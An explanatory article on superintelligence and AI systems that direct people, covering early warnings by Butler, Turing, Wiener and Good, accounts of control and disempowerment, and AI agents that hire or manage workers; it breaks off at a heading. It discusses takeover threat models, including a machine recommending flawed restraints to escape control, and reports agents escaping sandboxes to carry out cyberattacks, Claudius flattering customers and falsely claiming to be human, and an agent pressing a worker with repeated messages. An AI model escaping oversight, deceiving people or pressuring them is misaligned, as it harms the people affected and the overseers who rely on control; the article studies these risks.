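# Superintelligence and the shift from AI that follows human instructions to AI that directs people

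## Superintelligence and the early warnings that machines would take charge

People now instruct AI systems by asking questions, setting tasks or approving plans, and the systems do the work. In principle this could reverse, with AI systems deciding what should happen and people carrying it out. Writers have asked since the nineteenth century whether sufficiently capable machines would end up in charge.

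### What superintelligence means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that only matches a good professional in every field does not qualify either. Because the definition concerns only performance, a system could meet it without being conscious and without anyone doing what it recommends.

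Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are defined in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence is made up of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

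The forms of superintelligence differ in how much of their work a person could follow. A patient person could retrace the reasoning of a speed superintelligence, since a human mind might have taken each step, but the decision would be long past by then. With a collective superintelligence, a person might understand any one member without understanding the whole, much as an employee can know only one department of a large bank. Quality superintelligence is the hardest to follow because extra time may not help, just as it would not help a chimpanzee understand algebra.

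An essay on Edge, a website that publishes scientists and philosophers, gives several reasons to expect machines to get that far. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, though fast parts alone do not make a fast thinker. Machines may also have better architectures and learning algorithms, an advantage that is harder to predict and perhaps more important. People can also copy machines, so each new copy starts with everything its predecessors had learned. Copying probably bears most directly on whether machines direct people, since a system good enough to advise one hospital could advise every hospital at once.

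### Agents, principals and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions such as running code or sending messages. If the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the website is losing orders, the agent might read the server's logs, form a guess, change a line of code, run the tests and try something else if they fail. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for, in this case the owner. A customer who types a request into the shop's chat window also instructs the agent but is not its principal.

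Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its principals intend. Suppose the owner wants customers' complaints resolved and tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints. If the agent closes them all unread, it has followed the instruction without resolving the complaints, so it is misaligned, at least on this task.

Whether an AI is aligned is separate from whether it directs people. Suppose an agent cares about exactly what a shop's owner cares about and is better at running the shop. The owner may approve whatever it suggests, and after a year or two the agent runs the shop. It is still aligned, and the owner may be richer as a result. A misaligned agent can also stay subordinate and just do its job badly.

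### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) is a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, written while the English author was living in the country. Butler applied the ideas of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. He described machines as a new kingdom that followed minerals, plants and animals, and argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. Machinery had advanced from the lever to the steamship while animals had hardly changed, and people were giving it a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. Butler wrote that man would eventually become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

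He made this sound rather comfortable, saying the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He also thought the change had begun, citing the growing number of people who spent their lives tending machines. His own comparison with livestock shows that this evidence is weak, since farmers spend their lives tending cattle but still control them.

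Butler's last argument is better. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine and wrote that if this was impossible, that proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". On this test, whether people are in charge depends on whether they could still stop using machines, and much less on who appears to give the orders from day to day. The test is arguably too strict, since people cannot give up farming either, and few would say they serve their crops. But it identifies a kind of dependence that a list of formal powers would miss.

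It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. He signed the letter "Cellarius" and joked about a fertile union between two steam engines. In a second letter to the same newspaper, in 1865, he instead treated machines as extensions of the human body that increase human powers. He developed the ideas at greatest length in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), through which they reached Alan Turing, the founder of computer science.

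Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. Turing gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester with a weekly guest and a discussion panel. Most of the talk is about how a machine could learn. A schoolmaster who does not know in detail how the machine works teaches it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine records its past situations, its choices and how they turned out. When it faces a new choice, it looks up similar cases and goes by what worked. If those cases conflict, it at first applies a crude rule, such as counting votes for and against.

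In this scheme, the teacher's control over the machine weakens as the lessons continue. The machine comes to treat other conditions as desirable because they have so often accompanied the pleasure key. Turing thought that at a very late stage it would probably have investigated for itself how to settle conflicts between precedents. A mechanic, however, keeps the power to return the machine to an earlier state and have the lessons repeated if he suspects a fault. It is a little odd that Turing does not take this power into account in his conclusion.

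That conclusion is only a few sentences long and comes at the end. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

With "therefore," Turing draws a conclusion about control from premises about ability, but very able people often work for less able ones. He does not say whether the machines would seize control, be given it, or come to hold it without anyone having decided that they should.

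### Wiener on speed and the clever slave

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described two ways machines could take charge. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He first rejected the claim that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM's machines. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the mobility of the pieces, and periodically adjusted the weights to fit the record of games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer could not foresee how it would play, despite having chosen the features and written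 the learning rule.

The first way machines could take charge is by acting too fast for people to intervene, which does not require them to be more intelligent than people. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished, when their criticism is correct but too late to be useful. Wiener compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

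An off switch is therefore not enough, because people with full power to stop a machine may not know until too late that they should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand up because he no longer senses their position. For example, the owner of a bottle factory who sets it to maximum output can go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

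The bottle factory also illustrates what researchers now call misalignment. Wiener warned, in terms they still use, that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine that learns to wage war from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

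The second way machines could take charge is through their intelligence. Wiener observed that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

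Wiener's claim is a guess about history, since he names no such slave or master, and it is also open to doubt as a general claim. A slave has interests of his own, which slavery frustrates, but a machine need not have any. Bostrom has defended his orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine could have obedience as its goal. But the Greek slave could dominate his master without disobeying him. He could answer every question honestly and wish his master nothing but good. If the master asks him about everything and always takes the advice, the slave decides what the household does, even though the master still legally owns it. Willing service therefore removes the danger of revolt, but not the danger that the servant ends up making the decisions.

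### Good's proviso

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

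Three years later, Good described a role for the machines in government. The film-maker James Barrat quotes the passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter of his book about AI that a news site published separately. The chapter is also the best account of Good's later views. Good thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so to make up for problems their own existence had caused. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the robots they designed would cause unemployment. This is a stronger kind of dependence than the one Butler described. People who had accepted the machines' benefits could not easily stop taking their advice, because they would need it to keep the consequences bearable. Good also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the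 United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

Good made his best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote this sentence usually leave out the condition.

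Good required that the machine tell people how to control it. In his hopeful case, nobody has worked out in advance how to restrain an ultraintelligent machine. The machine works it out and explains what to do, and people do it, so they are already following its directions on who is to be in charge. The restraints cannot be what makes the machine docile, because it has to be docile before it will describe them honestly. People also need some reason to believe the description. A machine that wanted to escape could recommend flawed restraints, and by definition it would understand the flaw better than anyone who checked.

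It seems possible to follow instructions from someone better informed without submitting to them. A householder who follows a locksmith's instructions for fitting a lock still has the key afterwards. The householder can also test the lock and call in a second locksmith. Good's case is similar only if people can test the machine's restraints without understanding them as well as the machine does, and he did not say whether they could.

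Good later gave up this hope. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself that nobody read out. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant. In it Good, writing in the third person, said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Good was 82 when he wrote this private note, and it contains no worked-out argument, but blaming competition among the people building the machines was new for him. In 1965 he had thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile.

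### The position in late 2026

No existing AI system is generally agreed to be a superintelligence. The most capable agents can complete some tasks, especially in software, that take skilled people many hours, but they do not always stay within the limits set for them. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and carried out cyberattacks. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of 2061 for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence might arrive within ten years. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes superintelligence arriving soon after AI systems automate AI research.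 The survey predates today's agents, and OpenAI's leaders had a commercial interest in the subject. The forecasts also differ partly because they concern different milestones, since a machine that can replace every worker might still fall well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

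## What it means for an AI to direct people

In any activity that people and AI systems share, we can ask who sets the goal, who chooses the action, who carries it out, and who can overrule the choice without losing too much. Often no single party does all four. When a family moves house, the parents decide where to live, the removal firm's manager decides what goes in which van, the crew carries the boxes, and the parents can cancel the move if they are willing to lose the deposit.

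An AI directs a person when it chooses the action and the person carries it out. It can do this while still serving that person. A satnav chooses every turn, and a driver may follow it for hours without thinking, but he chose the destination and can ignore the next instruction if he accepts a few minutes' delay.

The reversal is complete only when people also no longer set the goals and can no longer overrule the AI. Either can happen without the other. The founder of a company may keep the right to fire its managers long after she has stopped deciding what the company is for. A king whose ministers ignore him can still announce goals, but he cannot stop the ministers from pursuing different ones. The founder is in the better position because she can go back to setting the goals whenever she likes, which suggests that the power to overrule matters more than setting goals.

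The consequences of overruling the AI have to be tolerable, because almost anyone can overrule almost anything if they accept bad enough consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to write its staff rosters. The manager's right to reject a roster is of little use if nobody at the hospital can write another one by Monday. Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how much of each safeguard is enough, which probably depends on what is at stake.

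### Advice, tasks, orders, manipulation and coercion

An AI system in a warehouse could get a worker to move a pallet away from a fire door by advising her or by assigning her the task. If it advises her, it tells her that the pallet is blocking the exit, and she moves it because she agrees it should be moved or because she trusts the system. If it assigns her the task, moving the pallet is next on her list, and she does it because she agreed to do this kind of work when she took the job. She doesn't need an opinion about whether it should be moved.

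An order is meant to settle what a person does even if she disagrees, so it needs authority behind it. Authority is the standing, by right or in practice, to have one's decisions followed. Armies use the word "control" for a commander's authority over what subordinates do. An AI could have authority in practice, because people do as it says, whether or not it could ever have it by right.

Manipulation or coercion would also get the pallet moved, but neither requires her to accept the system's advice or its place in her work. The system manipulates her if it bypasses her judgment, for example by falsely telling her that her supervisor is furious. Threatening to lock her out of the building would be coercion, because it leaves her judgment intact but makes refusing worse for her.

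One way to tell advice from manipulation is to ask whether the message would still work if the recipient knew exactly why the system had chosen it. The test is imperfect. Gruesome pictures on cigarette packets work on people who know why they are there, but it isn't obvious whether the pictures inform smokers or just frighten them.

An AI pursuing its own ends could also direct people by paying them, and it might prefer this to threatening them. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, compares this to nations that trade for what they could try to take by war. Threatened people would probably fight back, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, so hiring them might take fewer resources and be safer. An AI that directs people could therefore look much more like an employer than a conqueror. Bales notes that people might still lose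 some power, since economic pressure can also be a way of controlling them.

### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom sorted superintelligent systems into four kinds, which he called castes. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals, such as a route planner. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes an oracle as a system that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be very long-range.

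| Caste | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | The user, with the tool's output to hand | The user | The user, by putting it aside |
| Oracle | Whoever asks | Whoever asks, unless they always do what the answer recommends | People | Whoever asks, by ignoring the answer |
| Genie | The user, one command at a time | The AI | The AI | The user, between commands and perhaps during them |
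| Sovereign | People at the start, then largely the AI | The AI | The AI, or people it directs | Nobody, unless people have kept the means |

Bostrom thought it was less obvious than it looks that this list runs from the safest caste to the most dangerous. Ranking the castes by how far they direct people certainly gives a different order. A genie does the work itself, so it serves its owner without directing him. With an oracle, people do the work, and if they always follow its recommendations, the oracle is choosing what they do.

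The castes can also more or less imitate one another. If a minister asks an oracle every morning what her ministry should do and passes the answer on to her staff, she has turned the oracle into a sovereign that acts through civil servants.

A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 15* classed GPS driving assistants as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Both labels seem one step too high on the scale from oracle to genie to sovereign. A driving assistant only gives directions, so it is closer to an oracle that answers the same question at every junction. A self-driving car takes a destination, drives there and waits, as a genie does.

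How well a user can overrule a genie depends on what the genie reports. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists the ability to ask the user questions before and during a task as an advantage of genies. This helps only if the genie notices an ambiguity. A genie could also describe what it is about to do and wait for approval, but according to the reading-group notes, this would probably not catch a serious misunderstanding. A description of a large plan has to leave out nearly everything, so the genie must pick out the details its user would object to. If it misunderstands what the user values and doesn't know how, it won't know which details those are.

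According to the same notes, an AI that worked in an office and never tried to take over anything would be a "sovereign", and so would any human being if they were artificial. But office workers have managers who can dismiss them, so classifying a system as a sovereign does not settle whether people can still overrule it.

### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control without requiring a thing that is controlled, though the word suggests one. By this definition, people are in control when they can "set plausibly attainable goals" and can be relied on to reach them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Outcomes that are certain whatever anyone does don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, because no player can reliably win it. Control depends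 on people getting what they set out to get, so a great harvest isn't enough for a farmer who can't cook and goes hungry.

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals the entity, and whatever it uses to achieve them the system. Control then has four requirements:

- The entity must be able to set goals and to change them. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another route or book a later flight, and so save the holiday. If he refuses to change his route, he may lose all of it.
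- The system needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over. A thermostat and a heater do this for a room.
- The system needs requisite variety, a term from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings throw at it. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes the temperature once a year, or one that somebody has set never to run at full power.
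- The goals of the system's parts must fit the larger goal. A delivery company needs its drivers to aim at arriving on time, but it need not care whether one of them is also learning the guitar.

The last two requirements can conflict. A company that lets drivers choose their own routes can cope with more road closures, but also gives them more chances to do something the company doesn't want. Presumably, an AI agent with more freedom can likewise handle more surprises but also has more ways to go wrong.

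Chin and colleagues also write control as a function, f(g, s), which takes the value "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even when the second is a step towards the first. A driver can give up choosing the turns and still be in control of whether he gets to Leeds. The notation doesn't make control easier to measure, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliably" to the context.

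On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of the paper's examples is a court swamped with fake evidence made by AI. The court cannot find out what happened because it cannot examine everything (a lack of requisite variety), but no AI has set it a goal or chosen its verdict. A firm loses control in much the same way if it dismisses its staff in the false belief that AI can replace them. People can also be directed without losing control. The driver, for example, keeps control while following the satnav.

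The drawback of such a broad definition is that almost anything can take control away from people. A blizzard can take it from someone with a weak heater, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. A woman who can't leave town because of snow and a woman whose master forbids her to leave have both lost control of the same goal. Explaining how their situations differ requires an account of power.

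### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. One person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't. This can be legitimate. An honourable basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination".

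His second form of disempowerment, incapacitation, is the loss of people's power to do things, above all to build good lives for themselves by finding food and shelter and forming relationships. The third, disenfranchisement, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. People could be disenfranchised without noticing much difference in their daily lives. Bales imagines AI systems that leave people most of the Earth and use the rest of the galaxy for a civilization of their own. Nobody in this scenario takes orders from an AI, and people may live very well, but they have no say in most of what happens.

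Bales uses these distinctions to criticize a quick argument for worrying about AI. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that people will therefore lose power. The second step is true of domination, which requires someone to dominate. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and this reason concerns the power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of this power from the proceeds, and the cured patients gain power too. Bales thinks better arguments for the same conclusion exist but need further assumptions, such as that the AI's goals are large enough to require nearly all the available resources.

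Bales also gives a reason to doubt that a vastly superior AI would bother to direct people. An AI that pursues its own ends has a motive to seek power over people if it can use their labour or has something to fear from them. A weak system could not get such power, while a very strong one might do all the work better itself and have nothing to fear. A world in which AI makes decisions and people carry them out may therefore need systems of intermediate ability, and Bales leaves open whether such a middle range exists. His argument has less force where people ask for direction, since a doctor may want an AI's advice even if the AI has little use for doctors.

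Bales's account of domination draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, where nobody has the power to interfere at will in one's choices. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could. AI systems that controlled armies, wealth and advanced technology would plausibly dominate people in this sense without giving an order. Bales, however, concentrates on domination that someone actually exercises.

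Pettit's view and the set-and-get account can disagree about the same case. Suppose an aligned AI runs a woman's shop exactly as she wishes and takes up any new goal she gives it, but she can no longer remove it. On the account of Chin and colleagues, she seems to be in control because she sets goals and gets them. On Pettit's view, she is not free because she depends on the AI continuing to do as she wishes. That dependence may do her no harm if the AI never changes, but she can't know in advance that it won't. She can apply Pettit's test without predicting the AI's behaviour, by asking what she could do if it changed.

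### Five cases

For the driver, a satnav is an easy case, because he sets the goal, does the driving and can overrule its advice with little effort. The case is harder for other people. If the satnav sends thousands of drivers down one quiet street, any one of them can turn off, but the residents can't overrule it. Letting each user overrule a system separately may not help people who need all the users to act together.

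AI systems already direct some people at work. A delivery company's dispatch algorithm, for example, tells drivers which parcels to take and in what order. The company sets the goal, the algorithm chooses the action and the driver carries it out. The company can change the algorithm in an afternoon, while a driver who refuses its assignments may lose his income. So the algorithm directs the driver but serves the company, and if anyone dominates him, it is the company. Whether he has accepted a task or given in to a threat depends largely on what other work he could find. This example supports Chin and colleagues' advice to always ask who is in control and at what level.

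A doctor might follow a diagnostic system's recommendation in every case for five years, even though she and her patients set the goal and she is free to overrule the system. Her record wouldn't show whether she was still able to overrule it, because she may have examined every patient and agreed every time, or she may have stopped examining them in the second year. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, makes the same point about programming. If everyone used AI to write all their code, that alone would not show that they had lost any important power, so the post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with users. For the doctor, a better test would be to slip in some wrong recommendations and see whether she rejects them.

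Her case also shows that the four questions leave out who reports the facts. If the doctor sees only the system's summary of a scan, she can reject its recommendation but has almost no basis for doing so. This is why the control loop includes sensing. A person who can overrule an AI but learns everything about the situation from it has less power than she appears to have.

In the fourth case, a man asks his AI agent to get a parcel to his sister by Friday. The agent picks a courier, agrees a price with her and tells her to collect the parcel from the porter before noon. The agent directs the courier while it serves the man, who can cancel the job. The courier can turn the job down, and since the agent pays her and she agreed to the work, the arrangement doesn't seem to involve domination.

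But it is less clear who set the courier's goal. The noon collection is one small action among several for the man, but for the courier it is the goal, and the AI set it. Chin and colleagues similarly point out that taking on a driver is a minor operational decision for the delivery company but may be a major one for the driver. Choosing an action at one level sets a goal at the level below, so anyone who says who sets the goals must specify whose goals they mean.

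The distinction between setting goals and choosing means matters most for an AI that sets a government's budget. Suppose a legislature asks an AI to write the budget each year and passes whatever it proposes. Officially, the legislature has set the goal, say the welfare of the population, and the AI only chooses the means. But a goal that broad leaves most spending decisions open. Whether to spend the next billion on hospitals or schools depends largely on what the country wants, so the AI is in effect setting goals. Ministries then carry out its decisions, and some of what it sends them amounts to orders.

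The legislature can still vote down the AI's budget. In the first year this causes little disruption, because officials in the finance ministry can write another one. After twenty years there may be no officials left who know how, and rejecting the AI's budget may mean having no budget at all, even though the legal right to reject it would be unchanged. Elections might also lose much of their effect, since new members would face the same choice as the old ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI can weaken explicit means of control such as voting without an abrupt takeover, as it replaces human labour and thought. At some point the voters in this example would be disenfranchised, but it would be hard to name the year, because there is no agreed level at which the disruption from overruling the AI becomes intolerable.

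The case would be harder still if the AI also influenced what the voters wanted. Suppose they had learned about public spending mainly from AI systems since childhood, and approved of the budget every year. Bales accepts that shaping people's beliefs and preferences can be a way of exercising power over them. He does not count it as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar problems. Parents, schools and newspapers also shape preferences, and few people conclude from this that voters have no goals of their own. Asking who sets the goal does not help much, because the voters would sincerely say that they did.

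## AI systems that already assign work to people

Software has assigned work to people for more than a decade. Most of this software is simple and does only what a company set it up to do. In a few recent cases, an AI agent has also chosen whom to hire, and in one it recommended firing someone.

### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's job. When a passenger orders a car through a ride-hailing app, the software picks a nearby driver, calculates the fare and gives the driver a few seconds to accept. Delivery apps assign orders in much the same way. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner shows a worker which shelf to go to next and measures how fast she works by recording the time of every scan.

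Software can also penalize workers. When London drivers took Uber to court, its app logged drivers off for ten minutes if they turned down too many trips. Drivers whose average passenger rating stayed too low got warnings and eventually lost access. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an essay by an Iranian attorney in JURIST, attributes the ruling largely to Uber's tight control over drivers' routes, fares and access to the app. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's warehouse system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without any input from supervisors, though Amazon said that supervisors could override it.

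For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one algorithmic tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

These numbers overstate how much power software has. The OECD counted fifteen uses, including plain timekeeping, and a tool qualified even if it contained no AI or only collected data about workers without processing it. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) gives the much lower figure in its title for workplaces where such decisions affect employees' working lives. The OECD's narrower categories are more informative than its headline figure, and they suggest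 that firms are more willing to let software assign work than punish workers. In the four European countries, 69% of firms used tools that instruct workers, but only 35% used tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% used software to sanction poor performance and 23% to reward good performance.

Most managers liked the tools, and 60% said the tools improved their decisions. But 28% had seen cases where it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% had seen problems with following the software's logic. Adoption rates don't show how often managers overrule the software, which would be a better measure of who decides.

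As with the delivery company's dispatch algorithm, the employer sets the goal and can overrule the software far more easily than the workers can. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, lets some workers contest such software's decisions. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, but not ordinary warehouses. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

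Under the directive, platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor or make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of such decisions and ask a person to review them. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

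A platform could comply with the rule about closing accounts by paying someone to approve whatever the software recommends. To prevent this, the directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee the software enough training and authority to override it, and forbids dismissing them for doing so. They may still not have enough time to do this well. The directive also leaves software free to decide who drives where, and most of the software's decisions are of this kind.

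### RentAHuman

Uber's software assigns trips to drivers who have already signed up. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where an AI agent can hire a stranger for a single task.

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how an AI agent hires people through the RentAHuman site. A developer connects the agent to the site, for example through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI systems access to outside tools. The agent can then search people's profiles by location and hourly rate, and message anyone who looks suitable. If nobody stands out, it can post a "bounty", a task with instructions and a price, and choose among the applicants. The site holds the money while the worker does the job. The worker sends back proof, typically a photograph that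 records when or where they took it. Once the agent has checked the proof, it releases the payment.

After someone connects an agent, the worker is the only person who has to do anything until the payment. But people can step in at any point, and some tasks never involve an agent. Heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans write some of the requests themselves. RentAHuman tells customers on its home page to choose someone nearby "or let your AI agent make the match". The site's task count therefore includes tasks that AI did not set.

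RentAHuman has always had far more people offering to work than tasks for them to do. Within days of the launch, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents. By March, according to Becher, about 590,000 workers were competing for 11,300 open tasks. Tani reported more than 5,500 completed jobs, about one for every hundred people on the site. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't list the number of completed jobs. Creating a profile is free, so some people may have signed up only out of curiosity.

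The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to find work there for two days without earning anything. No agent contacted him, even when he offered to work for $5 an hour. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, and got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Becher adds that Rogers found human founders micromanaging the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own companies. The JURIST essay describes a first-hand attempt to sign up from Iran, which ended during registration when the site displayed a notice that bounties were not available in that country.

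One job looks more like what the site promises. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and, on the organizers' behalf, paid someone to deliver more. The founders have bigger plans. *RentAHuman*, their page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes paying people to record household chores as training data for robots, and a trial of a laundromat managed by an AI. It gives no results for either.

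On RentAHuman, whoever connects an agent sets its goal and can disconnect it. The workers are also freer than Uber's drivers to turn down a task, since hardly anyone can be living on the income from the site.

### When the hiring party is not a person

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be bound by a contract, and a worker cannot sue it for unpaid wages. According to the JURIST essay, the worker's contract might be with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform, and no contract or labour law was written for this arrangement.

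The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to make a contract with a person on behalf of whoever uses the software. A worker whom an AI agent hasn't paid may therefore be able to sue whoever uses the agent. In practice, it would be hard to find out who that is and to go to court over a $10 payment.

Employment law is less settled. The essay argues that the more exactly someone specifies a job, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee, and a machine may specify a job very exactly. But courts already disagree about whether drivers who work for one large company every day are employees. They would probably find it harder to call someone an employee for running a single errand for an agent.

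The essay is most persuasive on crime. Suppose a man tells an agent to find out a woman's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building in the morning, a second to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to see which car is parked outside another house at night. None of the workers knows that they are helping to stalk anyone. The man would be easy to prosecute if anyone could trace him, since he intended the result. It would be harder to hold anyone responsible if he had asked for something innocent and the agent had come up with the stalking by itself, because criminal guilt usually depends on what a person intended or knew. The essay calls this a new problem because earlier tools did not routinely produce instructions that their operators could not foresee.

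### Project Vend

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. The first, called Project Vend, was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. A version of Anthropic's model Claude, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves when it sent a request.

Claudius was bad at business. Anthropic reported that it charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and then free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, it agreed that the point was excellent. It did not reliably learn from such mistakes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent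 Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Andon Labs then put agents in charge of more machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than 500 users. The machines sold over $14,000 worth of goods but made no meaningful profit, and the company concluded that the agents were not ready to manage a business alone. Anthropic later gave its agents better tools but found that they still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has since become more enthusiastic. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better than the agent now running the machine.

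### Luna and Mona

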